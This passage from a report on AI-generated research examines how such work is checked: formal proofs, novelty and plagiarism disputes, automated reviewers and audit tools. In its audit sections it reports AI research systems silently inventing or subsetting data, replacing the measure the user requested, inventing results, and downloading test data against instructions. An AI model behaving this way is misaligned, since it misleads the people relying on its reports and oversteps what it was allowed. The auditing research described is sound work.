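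Thakker calls this a fall in cost of roughly four orders of magnitude, but the two totals differ by a factor of about 390. Even that comparison is unreliable, because the 40 hours are human labour, whereas the 17 hours are elapsed time, during which many copies of the model may have worked in parallel. Port reports an estimate that computing and electricity for the whole Navier–Stokes effort cost at least $10 million, but gives no separate figure for the formalization.

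Most results are much cheaper to produce. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding all ten August results cost about $2,000 in computing at its public prices. The estimate excludes formalization and the time people spent preparing the manuscripts.

An expert who referees a proof without a formal version has to follow every step. For major results, this often takes months or even years, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each of the 216 or so main results without formal proofs took only 40 hours to check, checking them all once would take 8,640 hours, or about five years of full-time work, and for many of the papers, only a few specialists could do it.

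With a formal proof, the expert can concentrate on the statement and its definitions. That could reduce the work from weeks to hours if the definitions are already in Mathlib, though new definitions would need more care. But someone still has to read the argument to learn why the theorem is true and whether its methods might solve other problems, and a badly written AI proof can make this harder than usual.

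A failed attempt to formalize a proof is harder to interpret than a successful one. The proof may contain a gap, or the library may lack background theory that the proof needs. A manuscript without a Lean file may therefore still be correct.

### Why experiments can't be checked this way

Lean checks that a conclusion follows from axioms and definitions. Mathematicians largely agree on the axioms, and the definitions specify exactly what a theorem is about. An empirical conclusion, such as the claim that binimetinib slows the growth of leukaemia cells, also depends on measurements. A scientist could enter the measurements into Lean as assumptions and prove that the treated cells grew less on average. The proof would be valid even if someone had swapped the labels on the dishes, because Lean cannot check whether the measurements are correct.

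Formal methods can still help with parts of an empirical paper. A programmer could prove, for example, that the code computes the median filter described in the text, or that a statistical formula follows from its stated assumptions. Such proofs would prevent some of the mismatches that audits find. They could not have revealed that the bearing detector had learned to tell two test machines apart, because the fault lay in where the recordings came from.

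The same limit applies to the Navier–Stokes problem. The equations treat a fluid as a continuous substance, but water is made of molecules. Lean can confirm that the equations allow a flow to reach infinite speed under a suitable force. It can't show how real water would behave as it approached that point, because the equations may no longer describe water accurately by then.

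## Whether the result was already known

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems and made progress on 11 more. He had relied on a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom for which problems were open. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution, and that GPT-5 had found the answers in old papers. The Decoder reported that Weil deleted his post.

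The finds were still useful, because Bloom could correct his list. Days earlier, Weil's colleague Sébastien Bubeck had accurately described a similar find, saying that GPT-5 had found that somebody solved problem 339 about 20 years before. Weil mistakenly treated one person's list as a search of the literature. His mistake was easy to correct because the model had supplied the references. When a system presents an old idea as its own and cites nothing, someone has to find the source before anyone can correct the mistake.

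### How an old idea can look new

A language model is trained on far more papers than any reviewer has read, and it can restate their contents in different words. Ordinary plagiarism software looks for matching phrases, so it misses a method that a model has renamed and described in a different order.

Earlier work can reach a system through its training data, which developers rarely disclose in full. Asking the model where an idea came from doesn't help much, because its answer is unreliable. A search tool may also fetch a paper during the run, even one published after training ended. Or a user may put the answer into the prompt by attaching an unpublished draft or writing background notes that hint at it.

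Unpublished work is the hardest to trace. A specialist who had read every published paper in the field would still miss a result that existed only in another laboratory's draft.

A match doesn't prove copying, though. Two groups that read the same papers and analyze the same data will sometimes reach the same conclusion independently. The later result isn't new in either case, but whether it was copied greatly affects who deserves credit and what can be inferred from the match about the system's ability.

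### Experts told to expect copying

In a study by Si and colleagues, reviewers rated AI-written research ideas as more novel than human ones. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead asked 13 researchers in language technology to assume that AI-written documents were plagiarized and to look for the sources.

The experts examined 50 documents. Thirty-six were new proposals made with Si and colleagues' code, four were sample proposals from the Stanford study itself, and ten were sample papers by the original AI Scientist. A score of 5 meant that the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 meant that much of it combined two or three earlier papers. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the people who wrote the supposed sources and adjusted the scores based on their replies.

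The source authors confirmed 12 of the 50 cases (24%), seven with a score of 5 and five with a score of 4. Another six cases had a score of 4 or 5, but their source authors could not be reached. Including them would bring the total to 18 (36%). The confirmed cases include five of the 14 samples that developers had chosen to show off their systems.

The Stanford proposal "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification" described a way to estimate the uncertainty of a language model's answers. Each part of its method corresponded to a part of a 2023 paper by Lin, Trivedi and Sun. For example, it used the term "resonance graph" for their "weighted adjacency matrix". The Stanford reviewers didn't notice the match, probably because their task was to rate novelty and feasibility, not to look for a source.

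Experts who are told to look for copying may overreport it. In four cases the source authors lowered the score by two points or more. But the experts had limited time and may have missed sources, so Gupta and Pruthi regard their figures as a lower bound. With 50 documents, the exact 95% confidence interval for the confirmed share is 13% to 38%. Like the audits, the study had no human comparison group, although researchers also reinvent methods without citing them.

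### What automatic filters catch

All 50 documents came from systems that already had a novelty filter. In the Stanford system, the filter works as follows.

1. A language model writes search queries about the proposal and sends them to Semantic Scholar. It uses each round of results to write the next queries, and stops after ten rounds or 100 papers.
2. The model scores the papers for relevance and keeps the ten most similar.
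3. It compares the proposal with each of the ten in turn, and discards the proposal if any pair is substantially the same.

A search for earlier work can miss a known idea that has been given a new name. For example, a query about resonance graphs may never bring up a paper on adjacency matrices. Comparing a proposal with one paper at a time can also miss overlap, because a proposal that combines half of one paper with half of another may look sufficiently different from both.

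Gupta and Pruthi wanted to find out which step fails more often, so they had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers and tested whether two language models could recognize the copies.

| What the model had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The copy and its source, side by side | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The copy and a search of Semantic Scholar | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| Only the copy | 1.3% | 32.7% |

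Both models usually recognized a copy when given the source, so the search is the weaker step. If they judged equally well when they had to search for the source, the search must have found it about 58% of the time for Claude (51.3/88.8) and 77% for GPT-4o. Gupta and Pruthi allowed only five rounds of search and 50 papers in this test, so the full filter might do somewhat better. Two other tools, the academic search system OpenScholar and the commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin, detected none of the 36 copies they received.

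Every document in this test was a copy, so the percentages measure only sensitivity. A program that labeled everything as plagiarized would have scored 100%. A filter used in practice also needs a low false positive rate, or it will reject good ideas because they resemble earlier work.

The filter seems to do much worse on the new proposals it was built to screen than on the disguised copies. It removes only about 1% of new proposals. Of the 36 that had passed it, source authors confirmed seven, or 19%, as copied or heavily borrowed. If those 36 were typical, the filter lets through about 19 such proposals for every one it removes, a sensitivity of around 5%. The disguised copies were easier to match because each had a single source and nothing added.

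These are old models, and a current one would probably write better queries and read more of what it finds. GPT-5 found solutions to the Erdős problems that a specialist had missed, which suggests as much. But it was searching for solutions to a stated problem, whereas a novelty filter has to find a paper that may address a different problem in different vocabulary. The filter also needs a rule for when to stop searching.

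### The gene-transfer test

Co-Scientist's third laboratory case was meant to avoid these difficulties by using an unpublished answer. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London studies pieces of DNA that move between bacteria by imitating phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a protein shell that carries its DNA and a tail that attaches to a cell and injects the DNA. Phage tails can usually attach to only a narrow range of hosts, yet the group kept finding nearly identical pieces of this mobile DNA in very different species.

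After years of experiments, the researchers concluded that the elements build their own shells but no tails. The shells leave the cell and attach to tails from various phages, including phages of other species, and each new tail gives the element access to new hosts.

In early 2025, before this finding was public, they asked Co-Scientist why the elements occur in so many species. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was that the elements interact with the tails of diverse phages to widen their own range of hosts. Penadés told the BBC he had emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and that the company said no. He said having this hypothesis at the start would have saved his group years.

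The group had already published part of the answer in 2023, in a paper showing that these elements make their own shells and steal phage tails. At the time, the researchers thought that an element could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. New Scientist reported that the paper was among the material given to Co-Scientist. The magazine suggested that the system might have succeeded because it missed this supposed limitation, which had held the researchers back, and concluded that it had received everything it needed.

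Penadés acknowledged to New Scientist that "everything was already published, but in different bits," and credited the system with putting them together. Gottweis and colleagues likewise say the system independently arrived at an unpublished result. The two sides therefore agree on most of the facts but disagree about how big a step it was to combine the published pieces.

The remaining step was probably small. Once a reader knows that an element travels with a stolen tail and that the tail determines the host, different tails are an obvious possible explanation for how it reaches different hosts. The people who asked the question also already knew the answer, so they knew which puzzle had a solution and which papers mattered. Someone who was still stuck might have supplied a longer and less helpful reading list.

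Two inexpensive experiments would show how much the system contributed. Google could rerun it without the 2023 paper, or give the same material to several microbiologists from outside the group and count how many rank tails first. If most did, the match would show that Co-Scientist can draw a conclusion that specialists find easy, which is still useful to a laboratory that hasn't drawn it. Experiments on the system's other suggestions would give better evidence about novelty. Penadés said that the system gave four more hypotheses, one of which his group had never considered.

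### The enzyme system

In the gene-transfer test, everyone knew in advance that a laboratory had the answer. In September 2026, people noticed a similar overlap only after a company had announced a discovery.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They collected more than 200,000 and wrote reports on the 20 most promising. One report described a system found in very large phages, which Anthropic named ART. It consists of a reverse transcriptase, a neighbouring gene for an unknown protein, and a long row of repeated DNA units. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool, but nobody at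 the company knows what ART does.

Some of this was already in the literature. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points to a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* that described such an enzyme, and a non-coding region next to it, in a phage called MarsHill. Anthropic acknowledged that the enzyme was known. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, the company claimed that Claude appeared to be the first to recognize the repeats and the extra protein. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

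Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been studying the same system for four years and sharing its research with Claude. The New York Times published his account, which The Irish Times also ran as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, he says that Claude had access to his thesis manuscript, the laboratory's shared folders and his emails with collaborators. His team had not published any of the work in a journal or as a preprint.

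Reports differ on how early the group had the RNA molecules. elDiarioAR dates both the enzymes and their sets of RNA molecules to 2022. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a summary of the New York Times story, dates the enzymes to 2022 but the RNA molecules to a little over a year before the announcement. The RNA date matters because the repeats, which produce the RNA, are what Anthropic claims as new.

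Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. It also said that Claude had not been trained on users' conversations and that Anthropic's molecular biology team had no access to them. Mestre doesn't claim to have published, so his account and Anthropic's first statement can both be true.

Mestre says he can't prove that his data played any part. He told elDiarioAR he thought it more likely that Anthropic's own scientists already knew of the sequences and steered the agents towards them with prepared data. Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026) reports his later statement to the Anadolu news agency that the two groups had found the same genes in the same viruses, and that the agents had received a narrow question and a dataset that experts had already processed. He would not say for certain whether his work had influenced the result, but he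 seriously questioned the phrase "autonomous AI discovery".

The company's preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), offers some evidence on the other side. It reports that the session transcripts show Claude looking directly at the DNA and recognizing the unusual repeats, and it links this to signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. If the transcripts are complete, they can show whether an agent opened one of Mestre's files or followed a hint from a human. But they can't rule out an influence from training, because a model that had picked up the idea in training might examine the same DNA and describe the repeats in the same way.

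Coincidence is also quite plausible. Both groups were looking beside the gene, where a long row of 200-letter repeats is conspicuous. The Insider reports that Mestre's group had analyzed data from a 2022 experiment, the same data that Anthropic says its AI found unaided. Mestre finds this suspicious, but if few experiments have recorded the RNA of such phages during an infection, any competent analyst would end up using the same one.

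Copying would be easier to recognize from details that aren't determined by nature. If Anthropic's first reports contained an error from Mestre's drafts, or drew an arbitrary boundary in the same odd place, independent discovery would be hard to believe. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) notes that outsiders can't yet compare the reports with the drafts. A neutral specialist could compare them confidentially.

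Anthropic could also repeat the search with a Claude model trained before Mestre shared his drafts. If the older model noticed the repeats, his data would not be needed to explain the discovery. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the older model might be worse at biology.

The dispute over autonomy doesn't depend on what happened to Mestre's files. According to Recul, Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists and said such systems are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". People chose the enzyme family and ran all the laboratory experiments. How much else they decided depends on the exact instructions given to the system and on how the dataset was prepared.

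### Records for a fair novelty test

Better records would have shortened most of these arguments. A developer who wants to convince others that a system found something new should keep three things from the start.

The full prompts, including instructions, attached files and any later messages from people, would show how much of the answer the system received. They need dates so that readers can compare them with the model's training cut-off and with when the result first became public. In the gene-transfer case, the prompt would show exactly how close the 2023 paper and the background notes came to the answer.

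A search log that lists every query the system ran and every page and dataset it opened shows whether the system found a result or derived it, or at least narrows the question to whether the model had learned the result in training. If Weil had read the logs behind the Erdős announcement, he would have seen the old papers. The logs should include searches that found nothing, because those show how thoroughly the system looked for earlier work.

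A specialist from outside the developer's team should look for precedents, search under older names for the same idea, and ask colleagues about unpublished work. Gupta and Pruthi's experts found sources that earlier reviewers had missed, and the main difference was that the experts had been told to look. For the enzyme system, a few emails to people who study reverse transcriptases in phages might have reached Mestre before the press did. He told elDiarioAR that he heard of the announcement from other experts who knew his work.

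A search that finds no precedent makes it less likely that one exists but doesn't rule it out. Suppose that 24% of a system's ideas have a close precedent, and that a specialist finds 70% of these precedents and raises no false alarms. Of 100 ideas, the specialist would pass the 76 that have no precedent and, on average, 7.2 that do, so about 9% of the ideas that passed would not be new. A second specialist who searched independently and equally well would reduce this to about 3%. A careful developer would therefore write that two named experts found no precedent, and let later readers judge whether the result was the first.

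Scientists who use AI systems can also protect themselves by posting a dated preprint, which establishes what they knew and when. A sealed deposit with a university or repository does much the same for work that isn't ready to publish. Mestre has chosen to stop using Claude and move his work to open-source models, which would reduce future exposure but can't settle the current dispute.

### When rediscovery is evidence of ability

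A problem with a known answer can still be a good test, because graders can check hypotheses against that answer instead of waiting for a cell experiment, and can mark a hundred in a day. The result is weaker evidence of ability if the system could have reached the answer without solving the problem.

If the answer was in the model's training data or search results, a match is evidence of recall or retrieval. Both are useful, and GPT-5 showed its ability to retrieve existing results with the Erdős problems. If the model had only the information needed to work out the answer, a match is some evidence of reasoning, and stronger evidence if informed people given the same material usually fail. Shadow evaluations use unpublished questions to test for reasoning rather than recall or retrieval.

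One match, as in the gene-transfer case, is rarely enough because it could be luck. If a question has five plausible answers, a system that ranked them at random would put the right one first 20% of the time. With ten such questions from ten laboratories, random ranking would get six or more right less than 1% of the time. The laboratories would have to agree on the questions in advance and report every result, and ideally, people who didn't know the answers would write the prompts.

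A good score on such a test would probably overstate how well the system does on open questions. Laboratories can only contribute findings that worked out, so every question in the test has an answer, and somebody has already phrased the question in a way that leads to that answer. A scientist using the system on a new problem can't assume either of these things.

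## Machine reviewers and audit tools put to the test

Old conference submissions can test a machine reviewer because somebody already knows the answer, much as an unpublished finding can test a hypothesis generator. The answer may be the human reviewers' decision or a list of errors that researchers planted in a paper. A tool can do well on one test and badly on the other. It can predict a decision just by recognizing the kind of paper that reviewers like, but it usually has to compare a paper with the records behind it to find a planted error.

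### The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer

Lu and colleagues built an Automated Reviewer to grade The AI Scientist's papers in bulk, using only the manuscript. A language model reviews each paper five times, following the NeurIPS reviewer guidelines. Each review contains scores for soundness, presentation, contribution and overall quality, a list of strengths and weaknesses, and a recommendation. The model then acts as area chair and makes the final decision in a meta-review of all five.

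The team tested the tool by comparing its decisions with ICLR's. One set of 1,000 papers dated from 2017 to 2024, so the model's training data might have included them and ICLR's decisions. A second set came from 2025, after the training data ended. The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of accepted papers that the tool accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. Guessing gives 0.5. The tool scored 0.69 on the older papers and 0.66 on the newer ones, so memorized decisions probably explain little of its performance.

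Lu and colleagues took their human baseline from the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, in which two committees judged the same papers. The false negative rate in the table is the share of accepted papers that the reviewer would have rejected, or 1 − s.

| | Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 papers | People, NeurIPS 2021 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| False positive rate | 0.52 | 0.17 |
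| False negative rate | 0.17 | 0.52 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the tool performs on a par with human reviewers. The averages are equal, but the tool and the human reviewers make opposite kinds of errors. The human reviewers rejected about half of the papers that the other committee had accepted, and accepted few that it had rejected. The Automated Reviewer accepted most of the papers that ICLR had accepted and about half of those it had rejected.

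ICLR accepted 44% of the papers in the 2025 set, so a rule that rejected every paper would have been right 56% of the time. The tool accepted about 66% of the set. The formula for positive predictive value gives the share of the tool's accepted papers that ICLR would also accept, both at a 44% acceptance rate and at lower ones.

| Share of papers the conference would accept | Automated Reviewer's acceptances that match | Acceptances that match at the human error rates |
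|---|---|---|
| 44% (the 2025 test set) | 56% | 69% |
| 32% (all ICLR 2025 submissions) | 43% | 57% |
| 10% | 15% | 24% |

If the conference would accept 10% of papers, an acceptance from the tool is weak evidence that a paper is one of them. Of 1,000 papers, the tool would accept 551, and the conference would accept only 83 of those, or 15%. Varying the false positive rate within its margin of error (±0.10) moves that share only to between 13% and 18%. The tool's rejections are more informative. Of the 449 papers it would reject, the conference would accept only 17.

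Lu and colleagues also report that the Automated Reviewer beat people on the F1 score, which combines the share of acceptances that are correct with the share of good papers found. But F1 scores from different sets of papers are hard to compare, because they rise with a set's acceptance rate. The Automated Reviewer scored 0.67 on the 2025 set, where a tool that accepted every paper would score 0.61. The people scored 0.49 on a set with a much lower acceptance rate.

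All these figures measure agreement with past decisions. A "false positive" here is a paper that ICLR rejected, but it may be sound and simply too minor for the conference. A "true positive" may contain an error that ICLR's reviewers also missed. A tool that matched every decision would therefore reproduce the reviewers' mistakes.

The Automated Reviewer was tested on papers written by people. It may make more errors on the AI-written papers that Lu and colleagues built it to grade, because it can't check whether the experiments took place.

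### Do newer models write better papers?

Lu and colleagues then used the Automated Reviewer to score papers that The AI Scientist had written with different language models, from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5. Papers from newer models scored higher. The model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.52), and the trend is very unlikely to be due to chance. The team takes this as a strong sign that future versions of The AI Scientist will be much more capable.

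A noisy automated reviewer can still detect a trend, because random errors average out over many papers, but a bias that affects every score does not. If the tool gives higher scores to fluent prose, tidy figures and a full list of caveats, newer models will score higher even if their experiments are no better, and the trend will look the same as if the research had improved.

Apart from the tool's scores, there is reason to expect some improvement, because newer models write better code and fewer of their experiments should crash. But the agents in the shadow evaluations were good at engineering and still chose poor experiments, and a score based on the manuscript can't separate engineering skill from the ability to choose good experiments. Experts with the code and logs could separate them by grading a sample of papers from each model without knowing which model wrote them. Even on the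 tool's own scores, papers from recent models only approached the borderline for a workshop.

### The Stanford reviewer on 200 human papers

The Stanford Agentic Reviewer also reads only the manuscript. It scores papers from 0 to 10 on ICLR's scale and comments on their strengths and weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues, who had used it to score the ResearchArena papers, tested it on 200 human-written papers submitted to ICLR 2025, half accepted and half rejected.

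| Average score | Accepted papers | Rejected papers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 5.59 | 5.34 | 0.25 |
| Human reviewers | 6.54 | 5.02 | 1.52 |

With 100 papers in each group, even a gap of 0.25 would rarely arise by chance, so the tool picks up something relevant to ICLR's acceptance decisions. But the gap is small compared with the spread within each group. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen accepted paper would outscore a randomly chosen rejected one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

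The human gap of 1.52 sets an unfairly high standard because the area chairs saw those scores when they made their decisions. Scores from a second panel of reviewers, which played no part in the decisions, would be a fairer comparison. Their gap would almost certainly be smaller, given how often the two NeurIPS committees disagreed.

The tool doesn't recommend acceptance or rejection, so Zhang and colleagues read its reviews and classified each one as an acceptance or a rejection. On this reading, it accepted 76% of the papers that ICLR had accepted and 52% of those that ICLR had rejected. This gives a balanced accuracy of 0.62, slightly below the Automated Reviewer's. If the conference accepted 10% of submissions, about 14% of the papers the tool accepted would be ones the conference had also accepted.

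The tool's acceptance rate also depends on whether the reader goes by its comments or its score. Going by the comments, the tool accepted 41% of Claude Code's papers and 22% of FARS's. If a score of 6 or more counts as acceptance, the rates fall to 21% and 1%.

Average scores can be even more misleading. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of Claude Code's papers met the standard of a leading conference, yet the reviewing tool gave those papers an average of 5.45, just above the 5.42 that the researchers calculated for a typical human submission. The tool also gave 102 FARS papers an average of 5.06, well above the 3.17 that human reviewers who had the code and logs gave on a similar scale.

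Automated reviewers may also focus on the wrong things. Liu and colleagues cite a comparison in which language models put more weight on technical validity than human experts did and tended to overlook novelty. They also cite a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals in which people were more likely to select proposals that human raters considered novel, but GPT-4o was not. They report that AI reviewers have given passing scores to fabricated papers, and that changes in wording alone have altered the reviewers' scores.

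### What an auditor gains from the records

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, a language-model auditor detected methodological faults better when it had the logs and code as well as the paper being audited. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah built the test cases themselves.

The researchers invented a task that Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2 could not have seen in training. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether to accept it. For example, the rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. Because the researchers controlled the rule and the data, they could design a separate test for each fault.

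To detect leaked test data, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A model that has learned the rule perfectly without access to the test labels should then score about 80% or 70%, respectively. A score clearly above that suggests that the system either used the test labels or changed the test.

Neither system looked at the test data, but both sometimes invented their own data or used only part of what they were given, without saying so in the paper. There was no sign that they favored measures that made their results look better. However, their choice depended partly on the order in which the instructions listed the measures, and they sometimes replaced the measure the user had asked for.

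In the later version of the study, Liu and colleagues report that the auditor was 53.7% accurate from the manuscript and 81.5% accurate with the workflow records. If the auditor is equally accurate on sound and unsound papers, and 10% of papers are sound, a pass based on the manuscript would raise the chance that a paper is sound from 10% to only 11%. A pass based on the records would raise it to 33%.

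In the first version, logs helped most with checking the choice of benchmarks, measures and results, which are decisions made during the research that a finished paper need not mention. Adding the code helped further when the system had implemented or evaluated something incorrectly. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require both logs and code for research by AI scientist systems. Their figures come from purpose-built cases with two systems and an artificial task, so accuracy on ordinary papers could be quite different.

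### Thirty-six planted errors

A person can also use an AI tool to search an AI research system's records. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that analyzes data over many rounds and lets a scientist choose the hypothesis for each one. After every step, it saves its results, reports and agents' conversations, along with each version of the code. A separate language-model agent, called the audit agent, can search these records and answer questions about them. In the version the team tested with people, the audit agent could not alter anything.

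The team took a paper about one of the system's own projects, on predicting how mutations affect proteins. Language models suggested 75 ways to misrepresent the work. The team removed duplicates, the easiest errors, and those almost impossible to find in the time available, then planted the remaining 36 in the paper.

Eight people then searched the paper for errors as they would for a conference review, timing themselves to a limit of one hour. Four of them, chosen at random, had only the paper and the code. The other four also had the saved records and the audit agent.

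| | Paper and code | Paper, code, records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The group without the audit agent found one planted error in four hours of combined work. The four people with the agent made 14 finds in total, though some may have been the same error found by different people. On average, each of them found about one in ten of the 36 planted errors. These results are worrying for ordinary peer review, where many reviewers don't open the code at all.

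The comparison doesn't show whether the records or the language model made the difference, because the second group had both, while the researchers barred the first group from using any AI tools. A third group with the paper, the code and an ordinary AI assistant would separate the two effects. The first group may also have been unable to confirm some of the planted errors, because these misrepresented the code, the logs or both, and that group did not have the logs.

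With four people per group, the clearest possible result is that everyone in one group beats everyone in the other, and even that would happen by chance one time in 70. The difference is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The findings that matched no planted error were not necessarily mistakes, since the paper may have had other errors.

Queen and colleagues also ran a larger test without people. They took 50 claims from a report on classifying variable stars and falsified 25 of them, for example by inflating an effect or deleting a caveat. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. An auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol scored an F1 of 0.965 with the research records and 0.268 with only the report. Flagging every claim would have scored 0.67, so the auditor must have flagged few claims when it had no records. It could also answer "uncertain", which is sensible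 when there is nothing to check a number against.

In ordinary use, far fewer than half of claims would be false. If the auditor missed false claims and flagged true ones at the same rate in the test, that rate was about 3.5%. In a report with one false claim among 50, it would then usually flag the false one, along with 1.7 true ones on average. Only about 36% of its flags would be correct, and a person would have to check which ones. Something similar happened in the human study, when a participant pointed the audit agent to evidence in a figure and the agent withdrew a supposed numerical error.

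How a system organizes its records also affected the results. The auditor did less well with the records of Kosmos and of a general coding agent. One altered Kosmos report gave the share of stars with data in a particular colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six audits caught this, because the dataset summary didn't include the true figure and only pointed to another file that did. In a report by the coding agent, all three audits missed the removal of a warning that the same data had been used both to select and to evaluate a model. The evidence was in the records, but scattered across separate experiments.

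The planted errors are contradictions between a report and its records, and the researchers say the test doesn't measure whether the science is correct. The audit agents also helped find some real faults. One agent traced suspicious predictions in the protein project to a file of test data that the system had downloaded despite instructions not to. The system had saved every step, so the team was able to return to the last state before the download, block access to the source and continue from there.

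### Submitting the code before the story

Reviewers who start with the manuscript see the evidence as the author chose to present it. Chen (2026), in *Review the Code, Not the Story*, proposes that reviewers of computational research start with the code instead. Authors would submit code, data, experiment scripts and a short list of claims. For each claim, the list would name the script that tests it, the measure, the methods for comparison and any known limitations.

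An AI system run by the journal or conference would then rebuild the computing environment, run the experiments and look for problems such as hard-coded results. It would also write a summary for the human reviewers. Authors could correct the code or the list of claims, which would trigger a new run, but they couldn't edit the summary. People would still judge novelty and importance and decide whether to accept the paper.

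Chen gives an invented example of three claims about a program that schedules network traffic: that it reduces delays, maintains throughput when data go missing, and works in real 5G networks. The experiment for the first claim runs successfully five times, but only on artificial traffic, so the system limits the claim to that setting. In the experiment for the second, one comparison method crashes at the highest rate of data loss, so that claim has partial support. The third has no script or data, and the summary lists it as unsupported.

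A fresh run outside the author's control would catch several errors that audits have found in AI-written papers, such as a score copied from a side experiment or a program that crashes because files are missing. The list of claims would also help with exaggeration, because each broad claim needs a script that tests it.

Under code-first review, authors still choose what to submit, so they could leave out the studies that went badly. A conference that adopted it should also require complete logs from AI scientist systems.

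A run can fail because of the conference's system rather than the author's code. Chen cites a benchmark on which the best agent reproduced published results in only 21% of the hardest tasks. That result is for older models, but authors would still need a way to appeal. Some experiments would cost too much to repeat in full, so Chen suggests running smaller versions with occasional full checks. No working system exists yet, so nobody has measured how many errors it would catch or how often it would reject good work.

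### Research records for machines

*The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the manuscript as the main record of research. Its format, the Agent-Native Research Artifact, contains the claims and the reasoning behind them, the code and settings, the raw results, and a map of everything the researchers tried, including the failures. Links connect each claim to its experiment and results. An AI agent can write an ordinary paper from the record for anyone who wants one.

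The format would allow three levels of automatic checks. The first takes seconds and confirms that every required field exists and every link works. In the second, a language model scores the argument against a fixed rubric, with criteria such as whether an experiment could support a causal claim. In the third, an agent runs small versions of the main experiments without seeing the reported results, so it can't copy them. Human reviewers would then concentrate on importance and novelty.

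Human-written papers also leave out much of what a checker needs. Liu, Pei and colleagues examined 8,921 requirements that experts had set for reproducing 23 machine-learning papers, and found that the papers fully specified only 45.4% of them. This is one of the few figures here about human-written papers, and it suggests that auditors would find many unverifiable claims in them too.

To test the format, the team gave AI agents 150 reproduction tasks from 15 papers. Agents given the new records succeeded on 64.4% of the tasks, weighted by difficulty, compared with 57.4% for agents given the paper and its code. The new format did better on eight papers, worse on two and about the same on five. If the format made no difference, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time.

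The advantage may come more from the extra information in the records than from their format. The team had compiled the records from the papers, the code and the experts' rubrics, and the judge scored the agents against requirements from those same rubrics. A fairer test would give the second group the same information as ordinary text. The experiment also measured how well agents could repeat the work, and did not test whether reviewers would find more false claims.

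The map of failed attempts may be the most useful part for checking validity. It would let an auditor see whether a result was the first of five attempts or the best of them, which neither the manuscript nor the final code can show. But an AI agent would write much of the map by summarizing its conversations with the researcher. If the agent recorded a crashed run as a negative result, every later check that relied on the map would repeat the mistake. The raw logs would still have to be available so that someone could check a sample of the map's entries against them.

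Better records also don't stop a system from inventing results. The judge found invented results in two of the runs based on papers and one of those based on the new records.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

Most of these proposals use one language model to check another's work. If both models tend to make the same mistakes, the second adds less than its error rate suggests. Suppose again that 10% of papers are sound and that each of two checks passes 80% of the sound papers and 20% of the unsound ones. Let ρ be the correlation between their verdicts within each group. The share of unsound papers that pass both checks is

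f² + ρ·f(1 − f)

and the same expression with s in place of f gives the share of sound papers that pass both.

| Correlation between the checks (ρ) | Papers passing both that are sound |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 64% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 1 (identical verdicts) | 31% |

One check alone gives 31%, so a correlation of 0.5 removes nearly three-quarters of the second check's benefit. The same reasoning applies to the Automated Reviewer's five reviews. Averaging them reduces the effect of one unusually harsh or generous review, but the same model writes all five, so any bias it has will affect them all.

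In an interview with Scientific American, the psychologist Molly Crockett compares the use of AI throughout science to a monoculture in farming, which is efficient but can lose its whole harvest to one pest. A shared error in research might look ordinary. Suppose that the AI scientist system with the bearing detector divides its recordings at random into training and test sets, overlooking that all the faulty bearings came from one machine. Random division is a textbook procedure, so a second model trained on the same textbooks may overlook the same problem and approve it.

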